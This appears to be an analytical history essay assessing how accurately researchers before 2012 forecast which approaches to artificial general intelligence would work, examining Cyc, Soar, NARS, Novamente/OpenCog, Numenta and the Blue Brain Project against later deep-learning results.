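# How Well Practitioners Judged Which AGI Approaches Would Work Before Deep Learning

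## What AGI researchers disagreed about before 2012, and how their judgments can be scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn and solve problems across most domains about as well as a person. The founders of artificial intelligence set out to build one in the 1950s. Their early programs fell far short, and most of the field moved on to programs that do one job, which AGI researchers call narrow AI. The usual example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) noted that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other problem unless people reprogrammed much of it.

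A small group kept to the first aim. The name AGI caught on after Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin (2007), who were building their own system, published a collection of papers called *Artificial General Intelligence*. Around 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006, according to an online introduction of the same title by Pei Wang (2007), a contributor to the book. His introduction runs up to February 2026. The researchers disagreed about what AGI was and how to achieve it. In their 2012 *Introduction* to a book on AGI theory, Wang and Goertzel still found no widely accepted theory, but they reported that most AGI researchers believed bundling specialised programs together would not produce general intelligence.

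### How each approach would handle a sentence

In the sentence "Anna put the milk back in the fridge because it was getting warm," a reader knows at once that "it" is the milk.

In the symbolic approach, programmers write down the necessary knowledge: milk spoils when warm, fridges keep things cold, and people try to stop food from spoiling. The program translates the sentence into logical formulas, one for each possible meaning of "it", and searches for the one in which Anna's action makes sense. This approach is based on the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, summarises as the view that minds exist mainly to manipulate symbols representing the world or themselves.

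Instead of writing a rule about milk, a connectionist trains a network of simple units on a great many sentences, using a procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections each time the network guesses a word wrongly. What the network learns about milk and warmth is spread across those connection strengths. Connectionism is one branch of the emergentist approach, whose followers expect intelligence to arise from many simple interacting parts. Other emergentists would start before language. A roboticist might have a robot handle warm and cold things in a kitchen before it learned the words for them, and an artificial-life researcher might let simulated creatures evolve until signals about food came to matter to them.

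Universalists start from a mathematical definition of ideal intelligence. Their ideal reader considers every program that could have produced the text so far and gives a program of $n$ bits the weight $2^{-n}$, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. It then uses the weighted mixture to predict how the text continues, including the answer to the question "What was getting warm?" Ray Solomonoff published this prediction method in 1964, and Marcus Hutter later extended it to AIXI, an ideal agent that also acts and collects rewards. No computer can run either one exactly, so in practice researchers approximate them.

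The integrative, or hybrid, approach combines methods in one designed system. A neural network might recognise the words, or the fridge in a picture, while a logical reasoner works out what "it" refers to. Many such designs are cognitive architectures, which are fixed arrangements of memory, reasoning and learning components meant to support a whole mind.

Each side thought the others were making a basic mistake. *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2012), a universalist paper, calls it surprising that mainstream AGI research relied on cognitive architectures, most of which imitated some aspect of the human mind. It says universal AI should be to those architectures what computers are to the automata of earlier centuries. It also quotes the other side's complaint that nobody had yet connected the mathematical theory with a complex AGI architecture in any nontrivial way.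 Integrative researchers thought each method captured some aspect of the mind well but none captured it all. They still rejected simply wiring modules together. Pennachin and Goertzel called that unworkable in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2007 book, and wanted builders to reinvent ideas from every school within a single way of representing knowledge.

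### Eight classes and four

In that chapter Pennachin and Goertzel sorted the field into eight classes. Goertzel (2014), in a survey also titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, used four: symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist. The first three come from a 2008 survey by Włodzisław Duch, to which Goertzel added the last. The two schemes line up roughly like this:

| Class in the 2007 chapter | Examples in the chapter | Class in the later scheme |
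|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | General Problem Solver, Cyc, Soar | Symbolic |
| Symbolic, focused on probability or uncertainty | Bayesian networks, Wang's NARS | Symbolic |
| Neural net-based | Stephen Grossberg's models of brain regions, Peter Voss's a2i2 | Emergentist |
| Evolutionary | John Holland's classifier systems | Mostly emergentist |
| Artificial life | Steve Grand's Creatures, Tom Ray's Network Tierra | Emergentist |
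| Program search | Hutter's AIXI, Jürgen Schmidhuber's OOPS | Universalist |
| Embedded | None | Probably emergentist |
| Integrative | Novamente | Hybrid |

The table puts evolutionary methods under "emergentist" because their users expect meaningful programs to emerge from random mutation and recombination, though Holland's systems mixed evolution with rules and could equally count as hybrid. The classification of "embedded" is a guess, because Pennachin and Goertzel list the class without describing it. If they meant systems whose intelligence depends on a body and its surroundings, the nearest guide is a survey of artificial cognitive systems by Vernon, Metta and Sandini, which groups roughly similar "enactive" systems with connectionist ones under "emergent".

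The borders between approaches were never firm. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) points out that Soar and ACT-R, two long-running cognitive architectures, both combine symbolic parts with numerical, subsymbolic ones, yet only ACT-R's developers call their system hybrid. Such labels affect which approach gets credit for a success. Goertzel's 2023 paper finds "some aspects of hybrid AI" in GPT-4, a neural language model, because users could connect it to Wolfram Alpha, a symbolic calculator. If every system with two kinds of parts counts as integrative, the integrative approach will get credit for almost any success. Goertzel uses a better rule in the same paper, classifying a system as a language-model system, whatever tools are attached, as long as the language model performs most of the system's work and directs the rest. By that rule the leading systems of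 2026 are connectionist and belong with the emergentists in the four-way scheme, although engineers carefully designed their overall structure and only the contents emerged.

### What happened, and why the line falls at 2012

In the autumn of 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Programs in the contest sort photographs into a thousand categories. Their entry, AlexNet, was a neural network with 60 million adjustable connection strengths that they trained on graphics processors. Researchers in one area after another then took up deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large data sets with large amounts of computation.

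Large language models came next. These networks learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write programs and hold a conversation. By 2023 a group at Microsoft saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. By 2026 developers were running such models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. None of the AGI projects in the table produced these systems. Pennachin and Goertzel had remarked that neural-network researchers launched fewer "frontal assaults" on AGI than others did. So a fair record of who judged well has to include people who never attended an AGI conference.

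AlexNet's 2012 result is a convenient cut-off because backing neural networks took less foresight with every year after it. The cut-off need not be strict, though, and one important source falls just after it. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of researchers between November 2012 and May 2013. Some respondents may well have heard of AlexNet's result by then, but no other survey as large and as close to the cut-off covered which approaches researchers favoured.

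### Four claims that sound alike

"Neural networks are the way to AGI" could mean at least four things:

- Neural networks will contribute. The eventual system will make important use of them.
- They will suffice. Given enough data and computing power, they will get there with no other major ingredient.
- They will come first, ahead of every rival approach.
- They will arrive by a given date, say 2030.

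A method that reaches AGI first must also be sufficient to reach it, so nobody should give the third claim a higher probability than the second. The date should be judged separately, because a person can be right about the method and decades wrong about the timing, or the reverse. Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches "might contribute the most" and let respondents choose several. Someone who chose "artificial neural networks" made only the first kind of claim, and it would be unfair to credit or blame them for the other three.

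Sufficiency is the hardest of the four to test. It corresponds to what Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call a plan: a prediction that anyone who carries out a certain programme will reach a certain goal. History tests a plan only if somebody carries it out. Most AGI designs of the 2000s got small teams and little computing power, so what the record establishes is that they did not come first. Whether they would have worked with a thousand times the money, nobody knows. (A defender can hide behind this for ever, of course, which is a reason to look at whether a project met its own intermediate goals.)

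Often a statement has to be interpreted before it can be scored. In 2015 Goertzel wrote that no one had yet shown how to get abstract reasoning or complex language processing out of a purely emergentist system. That was a fair description of the field at the time, but many readers would also have read it as a forecast. In 2023 Goertzel conceded that "part of this is not true anymore", since language models handle complex language well. Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable testable version of a statement, and they warn against the common tricks of exaggerating an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own.

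### Calibration, and the trouble with a single outcome

Calibration is how closely a researcher's stated confidence matches how often their predictions come true. Suppose a researcher makes twenty predictions and gives each a 90% chance. If eighteen come true, the researcher is well calibrated at that level, but if only twelve do (60%), the researcher is overconfident.

Much of the historical material is too vague to score. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that an integrative approach like that of their own Novamente system had "an excellent chance" of reaching AGI, which could mean 60% or 95%. They then warned that researchers' intuitions about their own projects are "highly chancy".

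Even if researchers had given probabilities, a single outcome would not be enough to judge their calibration. Suppose that in 2005 one researcher gave neural networks a 10% chance of getting to AGI first and another gave them 60%, and that neural networks did get there first. That would favour the second researcher, who gave the outcome six times the probability. It would not show that the first was badly calibrated, because things to which a well-calibrated person gives 10% should happen about one time in ten. Judging calibration requires a series of predictions by the same person on questions with separate outcomes, and very few AGI researchers left one.

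Including more researchers does not solve this problem. If a hundred researchers had chosen among five approaches at random, about twenty would have picked the winner, and some of those twenty would now have a reputation for foresight. A hundred answers are also not a hundred independent tests, because the same course of events settles them all.

Credentials are a less reliable guide to a forecaster's accuracy than a track record. Armstrong and colleagues compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, in which the founders of AI expected quick progress, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attacks on AI. They concluded that the Dartmouth predictions should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure, but Dreyfus's turned out to be more accurate. The comparison shows that readers at the time could have learned little about the predictions' reliability from the predictors'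 standing in the field. It cannot show that outsiders judge better in general, particularly since Armstrong and colleagues chose their cases for being famous.

The reasons researchers gave are more useful than which approach they backed. One researcher might have backed neural networks because brains consist of neurons, and another because learning systems would keep improving as computers grew cheaper. Both look right today, but only the second identified a cause of the networks' later success. Similarly, a researcher could have been wrong about neural networks and still have correctly explained what the networks of 2005 couldn't do.

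Research taste is the skill of judging, before the results are in, which research directions will work. *tastybench toward measuring research taste in llm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides it into strategic taste, for choosing which direction to pursue, and tactical taste, for choosing how to pursue it. Backing an approach to AGI depends almost entirely on strategic taste. Researchers learn within weeks or months whether a tactical choice worked, so someone with a long list of good papers has probably shown tactical taste many times. The same researcher may have made only one or two strategic choices in their career.

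### What is still open

Neural networks have contributed to progress toward AGI on nearly any definition of it. Whether they were the first approach to achieve it depends on whether AGI has arrived, which people dispute. As of 2026, Wang's view is that without an agreed definition, any claim that AGI has been achieved is a personal opinion. *Artificial general intelligence*, a topic page from the engineers' association IEEE, records disagreement over whether generality requires a body, whether it requires learning from as few examples as a human needs, and whether the ability to replace paid workers is the right test. In 2012, Adams and colleagues used a version of that last test, borrowed from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, which requires that machines be able to take over most of the tasks people do for pay. AI agents in 2026 do not meet this standard, if only because so much paid work is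 physical.

It is also unclear whether the current approach is the final one. Goertzel argued in 2023 that incremental improvements to language models could not produce human-level AGI, at least with realistic computing power, though such models might be one component of a larger system. He held that the models seem broad only because they were trained on the internet, and that they generalise badly to anything much unlike it. Part of his evidence was the weak multi-step reasoning of mid-2023 models. That evidence is weaker now, because the agents of 2026 complete long chains of work that those models could not. His broader claim about novelty is harder to test, and he has a stake in it, having spent decades on integrative designs. Still, if a later system needs a separate memory or a logical reasoner to close whatever gap remains, the neural-network researchers will have been right that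 their method would contribute, and the integrative researchers will have been right that it would not be enough.

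## What symbolic and integrative projects promised and what became of them

Most AGI projects never got the money or time their founders asked for, which makes their failures hard to interpret. Cyc came closest to a full trial. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, after writing AM and Eurisko, two programs that used hand-written rules of thumb to search for new ideas in mathematics and other fields. Both programs found interesting ideas early on but then stopped finding them.

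Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, attributed this to the programs' lack of knowledge. People learn at the edge of what they already know, often by analogy, so a program that contains very little knowledge can only learn slowly. Even Eurisko had only a tiny fraction of a six-year-old's knowledge. Lenat saw two solutions. One was to work out everything that evolution builds into a newborn, put it into a machine with a suitable body, and raise the machine like a child. The other, which he chose, was to type in the tens of millions of facts that a newspaper writer assumes every reader knows, after which the machine could read for itself.

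### Cyc and the day it would start to read

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives examples of what his staff entered: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. The staff wrote each statement in a logical language so that a program could chain statements to draw conclusions. Most statements hold only by default and in a particular context. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. The team first gave every statement a numerical certainty, but gave that up because dozens of people making up decimals for hundreds of thousands of rules would soon produce a mess. Instead, they had the program compare arguments for and against a conclusion.

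In 1989 Cyc held about half a million entries. Lenat expected it to hold about five million by mid-1990 and fifty million by the end of 1994. He wrote that at roughly that point it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own, partly from online texts. He meant this schedule seriously, although he was joking when he answered the question in his title with "September 1, 1994", ten years after the project began.

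He had some evidence for it. As the basic vocabulary settled, his staff could enter each new fact with less work, and he took this as a sign that the knowledge base was converging. But the trend showed only that trained people could add facts more easily. It was weak evidence of how soon a program would be able to read a newspaper without their help.

By November 1995 the team had put in 100 person-years of work, and Cyc held about one million hand-made statements, a fiftieth of the forecast. The comparison is rough because the team had moved to a more expressive logic, in which one general rule could replace a great many entries. A single rule about occupations, for example, saved them from typing a million others like "surgeons are rarely masons". Lenat by then called the exact count a red herring. The date for independent learning is easier to check, and Cyc had missed it. In 1989 the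 transition was expected in about five years, but six years later Lenat wrote that the project was "now moving toward the transition point" and gave no firm date. He said his hopes for the next ten years were very high.

In 2001 Lenat had a new plan for internet volunteers to help Cyc reach 100 million statements by 2007, but it missed that target. In 2016 he described the system as essentially done and turned to selling it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies, where a doctor could type a question in English and get back both the patients and the chain of reasoning used to select them. Cycorp, Lenat's company, has since advertised products for hospital operations and supply chains. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history, *Cyc*, puts the project's total at 40 years, 30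 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years. Liu found no evidence that it had produced general intelligence, and says the company's secrecy made matters worse.

Lenat had asked for tens of millions of facts and eventually got them, so Cyc's supporters can't say that nobody tried the plan at the scale he originally named.

Lenat's reasons held up better than his forecasts, but only partly. In 1995 he gave two example sentences, one in which the police arrest demonstrators because "they" feared violence and one in which the police arrest them because "they" advocated violence. He argued that word statistics could not settle who "they" were, but that anyone who knew a few things about police and demonstrators would find it trivial. He was right that the knowledge matters. Stephen Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, agrees "wholeheartedly" that an AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge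 of the world. But language models now handle such sentences routinely, having picked up the relevant facts by learning to predict text. Lenat's bet failed because he had ruled this route out. He thought a program would need to understand text before it could learn much from it, and he judged that the existing techniques for learning and language "would probably never scale up".

In the 1995 article, Lenat recalled starting Cyc in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success". If he really thought so at the time, the failure doesn't count against him as a forecaster. But the 1989 paper expresses no such doubt. In it he "fully" expected Cyc to set off a renaissance in machine learning, and looked forward to his own rehabilitation as a learning researcher in the late 1990s. His confidence may have grown over five years of progress. Even so, his modest estimate first appeared in print after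 the deadline had passed, so it deserves less weight than one made before it.

Others who worked near the project take a kinder view. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, an early member of the team who was later at Google, says that techniques with roots in Cyc have affected most people's lives, including ways of representing context and reasoning at scale. Near the end of his life, Lenat proposed building an engine like Cyc into language models. Not all supporters of logic relied on entering knowledge by hand. John Sowa (2026), in *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc*, writes that he and Lenat agreed on the fundamental issues, but that since 2000 he and a colleague have put more effort into deriving knowledge automatically from existing sources. Their company has now added language models to its symbolic methods.

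### Projects that set no date

Unusually, Lenat left forecasts that anyone can check. The best-known contemporary of Cyc was the Japanese government's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and ran for about a decade. Its engineers planned parallel computers whose basic operation would be a step of logical inference, and they hoped that people would eventually talk to these machines in ordinary language. They built parallel inference machines, but not ones that people could talk to this way, and ordinary chips became so fast that special hardware for logic lost its appeal. The project also led indirectly to Cyc, which began at MCC, a research consortium that American companies formed partly because they feared Japanese competition.

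Pennachin and Goertzel regard the Fifth Generation as an early attempt to put all the pieces of intelligence together, and blame its failure on the "lack of an underlying theory of mind". They complain that other researchers wrongly concluded from it that integration is a bad idea. They may be right, but anyone can say afterwards that a failed project lacked a sound theory, so an explanation like this one would protect the integrative approach from almost any evidence.

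Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. It works with rules of the form "if this is the situation, consider doing that". When two rules recommend different moves and no third rule chooses between them, Soar treats this as an impasse. It makes the choice a subproblem, works through the options, and stores the answer as a new rule so that the same impasse doesn't come up again. Newell hoped that one such mechanism could underlie a unified theory of human thought. The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R at the same university. It also runs on rules, but adds numerical quantities that determine how quickly it retrieves a memory and which rule it applies. Researchers use it to predict how long people take to do a task and what mistakes they make.

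Neither Soar nor ACT-R is known for a dated forecast of AGI. In 2007 Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that Soar had "once appeared to be grasping at the goal of human-level AGI" and had since retreated into testing theories in cognitive science. They found ACT-R excellent for modelling people on fairly narrow and simple tasks. A psychologist might well call that a success, but neither project got nearly as far toward a general machine as its early admirers hoped. One reason, in Soar's case, is that the classic version made new rules from reasoning it had already done, so it got faster at using what its programmers had given it without learning much about the world.

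Pei Wang's NARS, in development since the 1980s, is a symbolic system for reasoning with too little knowledge and too little time. Each belief carries two numbers. The frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and the confidence depends on how much evidence there is:

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

Here $w$ is the amount of evidence, $w^+$ is the favourable part, and $k$ is a constant, usually 1. After one white swan, "swans are white" has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. After ten swans, nine of them white, the frequency falls to 0.9 and the confidence rises to 0.91. A system like this can revise its beliefs smoothly, which Cyc's builders found hard to achieve. Pennachin and Goertzel noted that others had tried uncertain logics before, though never with such explicit AGI ambitions. NARS remains a research system with a small following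 and has never had resources close to Cyc's.

Stan Franklin's LIDA, at the University of Memphis, is based on global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness by the psychologist Bernard Baars. Several times a second, small processes form coalitions around something the system has perceived or remembered. The system broadcasts the content of the strongest coalition to all the other components, and any of them may respond or learn from it. An earlier version found new postings for sailors in the US Navy. Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, writes that it is unclear whether Franklin or Baars meant the theory to apply beyond humanlike minds. LIDA, too, has remained a research project.

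### Novamente, and components that rescue one another

Ben Goertzel, by contrast, often gave dates. His Novamente project rested on an idea he calls cognitive synergy. On this view, a mind needs separate ways of handling facts, skills, past episodes, attention and goals, and each runs into its own combinatorial explosion. The components must be able to help each other when one gets stuck.

Suppose a character in a simulated world has to find a ball that its teacher has hidden. If a logical reasoner has 20 possible inferences at each step, a chain of five steps can go $20^5$ ways, or 3.2 million. But the memory of earlier games may contain several cases of balls behind the sofa, and the component that manages attention can then raise the priority of facts about the sofa. If that leaves four promising inferences at each step, only 1,024 chains remain, and the reasoner can finish. In the 2017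 paper Goertzel expresses the idea as an inequality between the costs of different paths. In simplified form, synergy exists when

$$c_{\text{out}} + c_2 + c_{\text{back}} < c_1$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of solving the problem within the first component, $c_2$ the cost of solving it in another, and the other two terms are the costs of translating the problem there and the answer back. Translation has to be cheap, then. This is why Goertzel wanted all the components to work on one shared store of nodes and links, and why he and Pennachin thought they had to reinvent each school's methods to fit it.

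A blog post, *AI Coming to a Computer Near You in 2014!* (2006), reports the company's project plan, which called for an artificial infant learning in a simulated world by 2007 and the equivalent of a young child by 2009 at the latest. Also in 2006, Goertzel gave a talk titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The Singularity is the point at which machines begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow. In another talk, Goertzel (2007) gave dates for both his own project and the field. The New Atlantis (2009), covering the Singularity Summit conference, reported that he now put the remaining time at seven years and that he ended by asking for money and C++ programmers.

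| Occasion | Forecast | Condition | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project plan, 2006 | Human-level AI in six years | Proper funding | 2012 |
| Talk, 2006 | Ten years to a positive Singularity | A serious effort | 2016 |
| Talk, early 2007 | AGI from Novamente in five years | Enough funding, and everything going right | 2012 |
| Same talk | Powerful AGI "quite possibly", by computer-science methods | A concerted funding effort | 2020 |
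| Talk, 2009 | Seven years left | A serious effort, as in 2006 | 2016 |
| Later roadmap for OpenCog | Full human-level AGI | Not stated | 2019–2021 |

Nearly every row in the table has a condition. Novamente never received the funding its prediction depended on, so it would be unfair to mark the 2012 date as simply false. Goertzel said in 2007 that the system had been a spare-time project since 2001 and had only just acquired three full-time staff. Customers such as the National Institutes of Health paid for parts of the software to analyse biological data or language, but none of them wanted to pay for a system that could understand itself.

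The record does allow a check on how well Goertzel judged how much work remained. In 2007 he put the implementation at "maybe 40 percent complete", while the character in the simulated world was learning to play fetch and to remember that a hidden object still exists. In 2008 the work moved into OpenCog, an open-source successor. Some years later Goertzel and Yu, in *From here to AGI*, conceded that complex AGI architectures "remain partially implemented and inadequately tested". *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* still leaves measuring the synergy in a real design to future work. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), published sixteen years after the 40 percent estimate, describes a rebuilt software framework. Its default design is still CogPrime, which the team put together in 2012, with a warning that the design may yet change heavily.

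Part of the difficulty comes from the theory that intelligence appears only once all the components work together. If that is true, a project's builders can learn very little from a half-built system about whether the whole will succeed, and they can always reasonably hope that the missing half will make the difference. They could work for decades without being able to tell whether the project was on the right track.

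Pennachin and Goertzel did not make their 2007 claim of an "excellent chance" conditional on funding. They did not say their design would be first, so whether they were right is strictly still an open question. But they also called such intuitions "highly chancy" and warned that a good percentage of the book's contributors must be significantly wrong. They allowed that AGI might come from methods "totally unrelated" to anything in the book. If ten rival designs compete and at most one can get there first, their chances of being first average no more than 10%. Putting Novamente far above that average requires a strong argument, and the chapter's case for combining the schools applied equally well to any other integrative project.

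Like Goertzel, most of those who answered a poll at the 2009 AGI conference favoured integrative designs. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, a minor survey from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, still called CogPrime "the most promising route to reach AGI". Its reason is that CogPrime roughly reproduces what AIXI does, using a probabilistic logic in place of the part that no computer can run. This doesn't support the conclusion, because a proof about an ideal agent does not carry over to a program that resembles it in outline.

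In the 2007 talk, Goertzel also said that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, but his own predictions turned out nearly the opposite way. He proposed 2020 for AGI through computer science and guessed that emulating the brain would take until about 2040. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Huang gave no definition or test. If Huang is right, Goertzel's date was six years early, a reasonable error for a forecast made that far ahead, and he was also right that AGI would not have to wait for neuroscience. The concerted funding he asked for also arrived, but it went to people using a different method.

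### Three hundred architectures

Novamente and LIDA were two of many cognitive architectures. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) put the total at around three hundred, at least a third of them active. They studied 84, choosing only implemented architectures with at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications. They found more than 900 practical projects for these 84, and their bibliography had 2,500 items. Symbolic designs were especially popular from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, but most new architectures after 2000 were hybrids. So opinion among people building cognitive architectures had moved toward integration well before 2012.

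Only a handful of the 84 architectures explicitly aimed at AGI, including Soar, ACT-R, NARS, LIDA and CogPrime, so those figures should not be read as 84 failed attempts at it. Others dealt with one aspect of thought, such as attention or emotion, or with a single job, such as inspecting surfaces for defects (ARDIS) or composing music (MusiCog). Kotseruba and Tsotsos even write that Cyc makes no claims about general intelligence, which would have surprised readers of Lenat in 1989 and suggests how far the project's public ambitions had shrunk. Their selection also makes the field look more successful than it was, because it excluded designs that nobody ever got working. They counted a project as active if it had published a paper or updated its website within a year.

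The effort produced useful software and good models of particular human abilities, but it lacked a way to show that one design was worse than another. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that architectures were difficult to compare and evaluate because each started from its own premises, with no agreed theory of cognition. A researcher could work on an architecture for twenty years, publish steadily and satisfy customers, and never learn clearly whether it was a better route to general intelligence than its rivals, so researchers' judgment had little chance to improve.

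Deep learning was already well under way when they wrote. They acknowledged that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was addressing important problems, but judged that its models did not yet represent a unified model of intelligence, which was true in 2016. Cognitive architects had always judged each other's work by the same standard, that a design should first have a place for every part of intelligence.

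### Do today's agents prove the integrators right?

Some researchers now say that the integrative camp won after all. An AI agent in 2026 combines a neural network with other software. It searches the web, runs programs it has written, keeps notes in files, and can submit a mathematical proof to a checker that accepts only valid steps. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for decades that neural networks need symbolic machinery, claimed in 2025 that models that call code interpreters had vindicated "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines the two. Paul Rosenbloom, who helped build Soar and later designed the hybrid architecture Sigma, proposed in 2023 to replace the physical symbol system hypothesis with a hybrid version that also covers neural networks.

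Some ideas from these projects have counterparts in current AI systems. Kotseruba and Tsotsos mention a "Standard Model of the Mind" that Laird, Rosenbloom and a colleague based on what Soar, ACT-R and Sigma had in common. It has a working memory, long-term stores for facts and for skills, and separate parts for perception and action. These are fairly easy to match with an agent's current text, saved notes and tools. The idea that components can rescue one another also has a counterpart. A proof search that uses only logic has too many possible steps to try, so a trained network narrows them to a few plausible ones, and a proof checker catches the network's mistakes. Goertzel's inequality describes this arrangement quite well.

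A result from September 2026 shows how much the software around a model can matter. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal for itself. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The 37-point difference is fair evidence for the view that memory deserves as much attention as learning.

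But the adapter only stopped the software from discarding the network's work. It added no logical reasoner or store of common sense, and the same is true of much of the rest of an agent. Without tools, the network can still hold a conversation, write a program and explain a joke, though less reliably. The tools themselves are a search engine, a code interpreter and a proof checker, which all existed for years without anyone considering them a general intelligence. By Goertzel's 2023 rule, which classifies a system by the part that contributes most, these agents are neural systems with tools.

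The connections between an agent's network and its tools also differ from the kind Goertzel proposed. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), components need access to each other's internal states so that they can help when one gets stuck. An agent's tools have no access to the network's internal states. The network only sends a tool a line of text or code and gets text back. This looks much like the plain wiring-together of modules that Pennachin and Goertzel had called unworkable. A defender could fairly answer that integration needs a common representation, and that ordinary language has turned out to be the one they were looking for. But they chose a different representation, and they had not expected one component to learn language from text and then run everything else.

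In the same 2021 work, Goertzel wrote that designing a framework like OpenCog amounts to specialising programs "by hand", because no automatic method could cope with that degree of complexity. This remark explains the disagreement better than the word "hybrid" does. Lenat had said much the same about knowledge, which he thought people would have to type in because machines could not yet learn it. Both men were right that a general intelligence needs a great deal of internal structure, but they underestimated how much of it training could supply. Lenat made this mistake in the 1980s, when hardly anyone could have known, and Goertzel made it a year after GPT-3, when the evidence was already coming in.

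Lenat also foresaw a combination. In 1995, while imagining a video recorder that programs itself, he wrote that the most powerful system would probably be "some sort of hybrid". He was right, but his prediction gave nobody a reason to prefer Cyc. Marcus has a better claim to foresight than most, because he named a specific weakness, unreliable step-by-step reasoning, and a specific remedy, and developers did improve their models by letting them run code. His claim would be stronger if the remedy had needed the kind of symbolic machinery that AGI researchers were building before 2012, but it mostly needed a programming language and a network that had learned to use one.

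## What emergentist, neural and universalist AGI projects promised and what became of them

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that learned from data. Most AGI projects of the 2000s that focused on brains, networks or learning were nevertheless nearly as far from what eventually worked as Cyc was.

The recipe that succeeded has four ingredients: one general training objective for the whole system, such as predicting the next word of a text; gradient descent; and very large amounts of data and of computation. In gradient descent, a computer works out whether a slightly higher or lower strength for each connection in the network would have reduced the error, moves the strength a small step that way, and repeats with new examples. Back-propagation is the standard way to calculate these steps in a network with several layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion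 connection strengths and was trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words. Developers have since added stages that reward a model for good answers or finished tasks, but those also use gradient descent.

### Copying the cortex

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, argued in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* that nobody would build intelligent machines without first understanding the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In 2005 he co-founded Numenta to turn his theory of it into software. In his design, hierarchical temporal memory, each region of the system learns which patterns usually follow one another and predicts what comes next. When it recognizes a sequence, it passes a label for that sequence to a higher region, which looks for sequences among the labels and sends predictions back down. In later versions only about 2% of a region's cells are active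 at once, and each cell strengthens its links to cells that were active just before it. This learning rule is local, so no error signal travels back through the whole network.

Hawkins deserves credit for putting prediction at the centre of intelligence years before AI developers did so with language models. But Numenta's best-known use for the system was spotting unusual behaviour in data streams, such as the load on a computer server. By 2023 the company was selling software that ran ordinary language models more cheaply on standard processors.

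Hawkins's group has since started over with a new design. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes a platform in which all aspects of intelligence come from one mechanism that combines sensing and movement. Its first system, Monty, moves a small sensor over an object and stores what it finds in a coordinate system attached to that object. To recognise something, it tracks thousands of guesses about what the object is and how it is turned, and updates them with each new observation. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reported the first quantitative tests, on a standard set of household objects. Monty learned quickly and continually, whereas deep networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they train on something new. That is a real advantage, but twenty years after Numenta's founding the group was still working on object recognition, and the paper calls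 Monty "nascent". Meanwhile, language models learned to write programs and prove theorems although their developers did not understand the cortex, so Hawkins's main claim of 2004 looks wrong on most meanings of "intelligent".

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, wanted to copy the brain much more literally. His Blue Brain Project, which started in 2005, used supercomputers to simulate individual neurons, including their branching shapes and the electrical currents through their membranes. At a conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said his team could build a human brain in ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his larger Human Brain Project as a flagship, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over a decade.

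In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's narrow focus and its management. A mediator largely agreed with them, and Markram lost his leading role in 2015. That same year, Blue Brain published its simulation of a tiny piece of rat cortex containing about 31,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, nearly three million times as many. Later models of rat cortex reached about four million neurons. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, leaving brain atlases, specialised computers and shared research software, and Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

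Markram's ten-year forecast plainly failed, although he had received more money than any AGI project in this history. Even a finished simulation might have been little use as a route to AGI, because his team tuned the model to match recordings from tissue rather than to perform tasks. A simulated adult brain would also need the connections that a particular person acquired over a lifetime, and no one could measure those. But many of the project's scientists wanted to understand brains and their diseases, and the failed forecast is weak evidence about the value of that work.

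### Evolving a brain for a robot kitten

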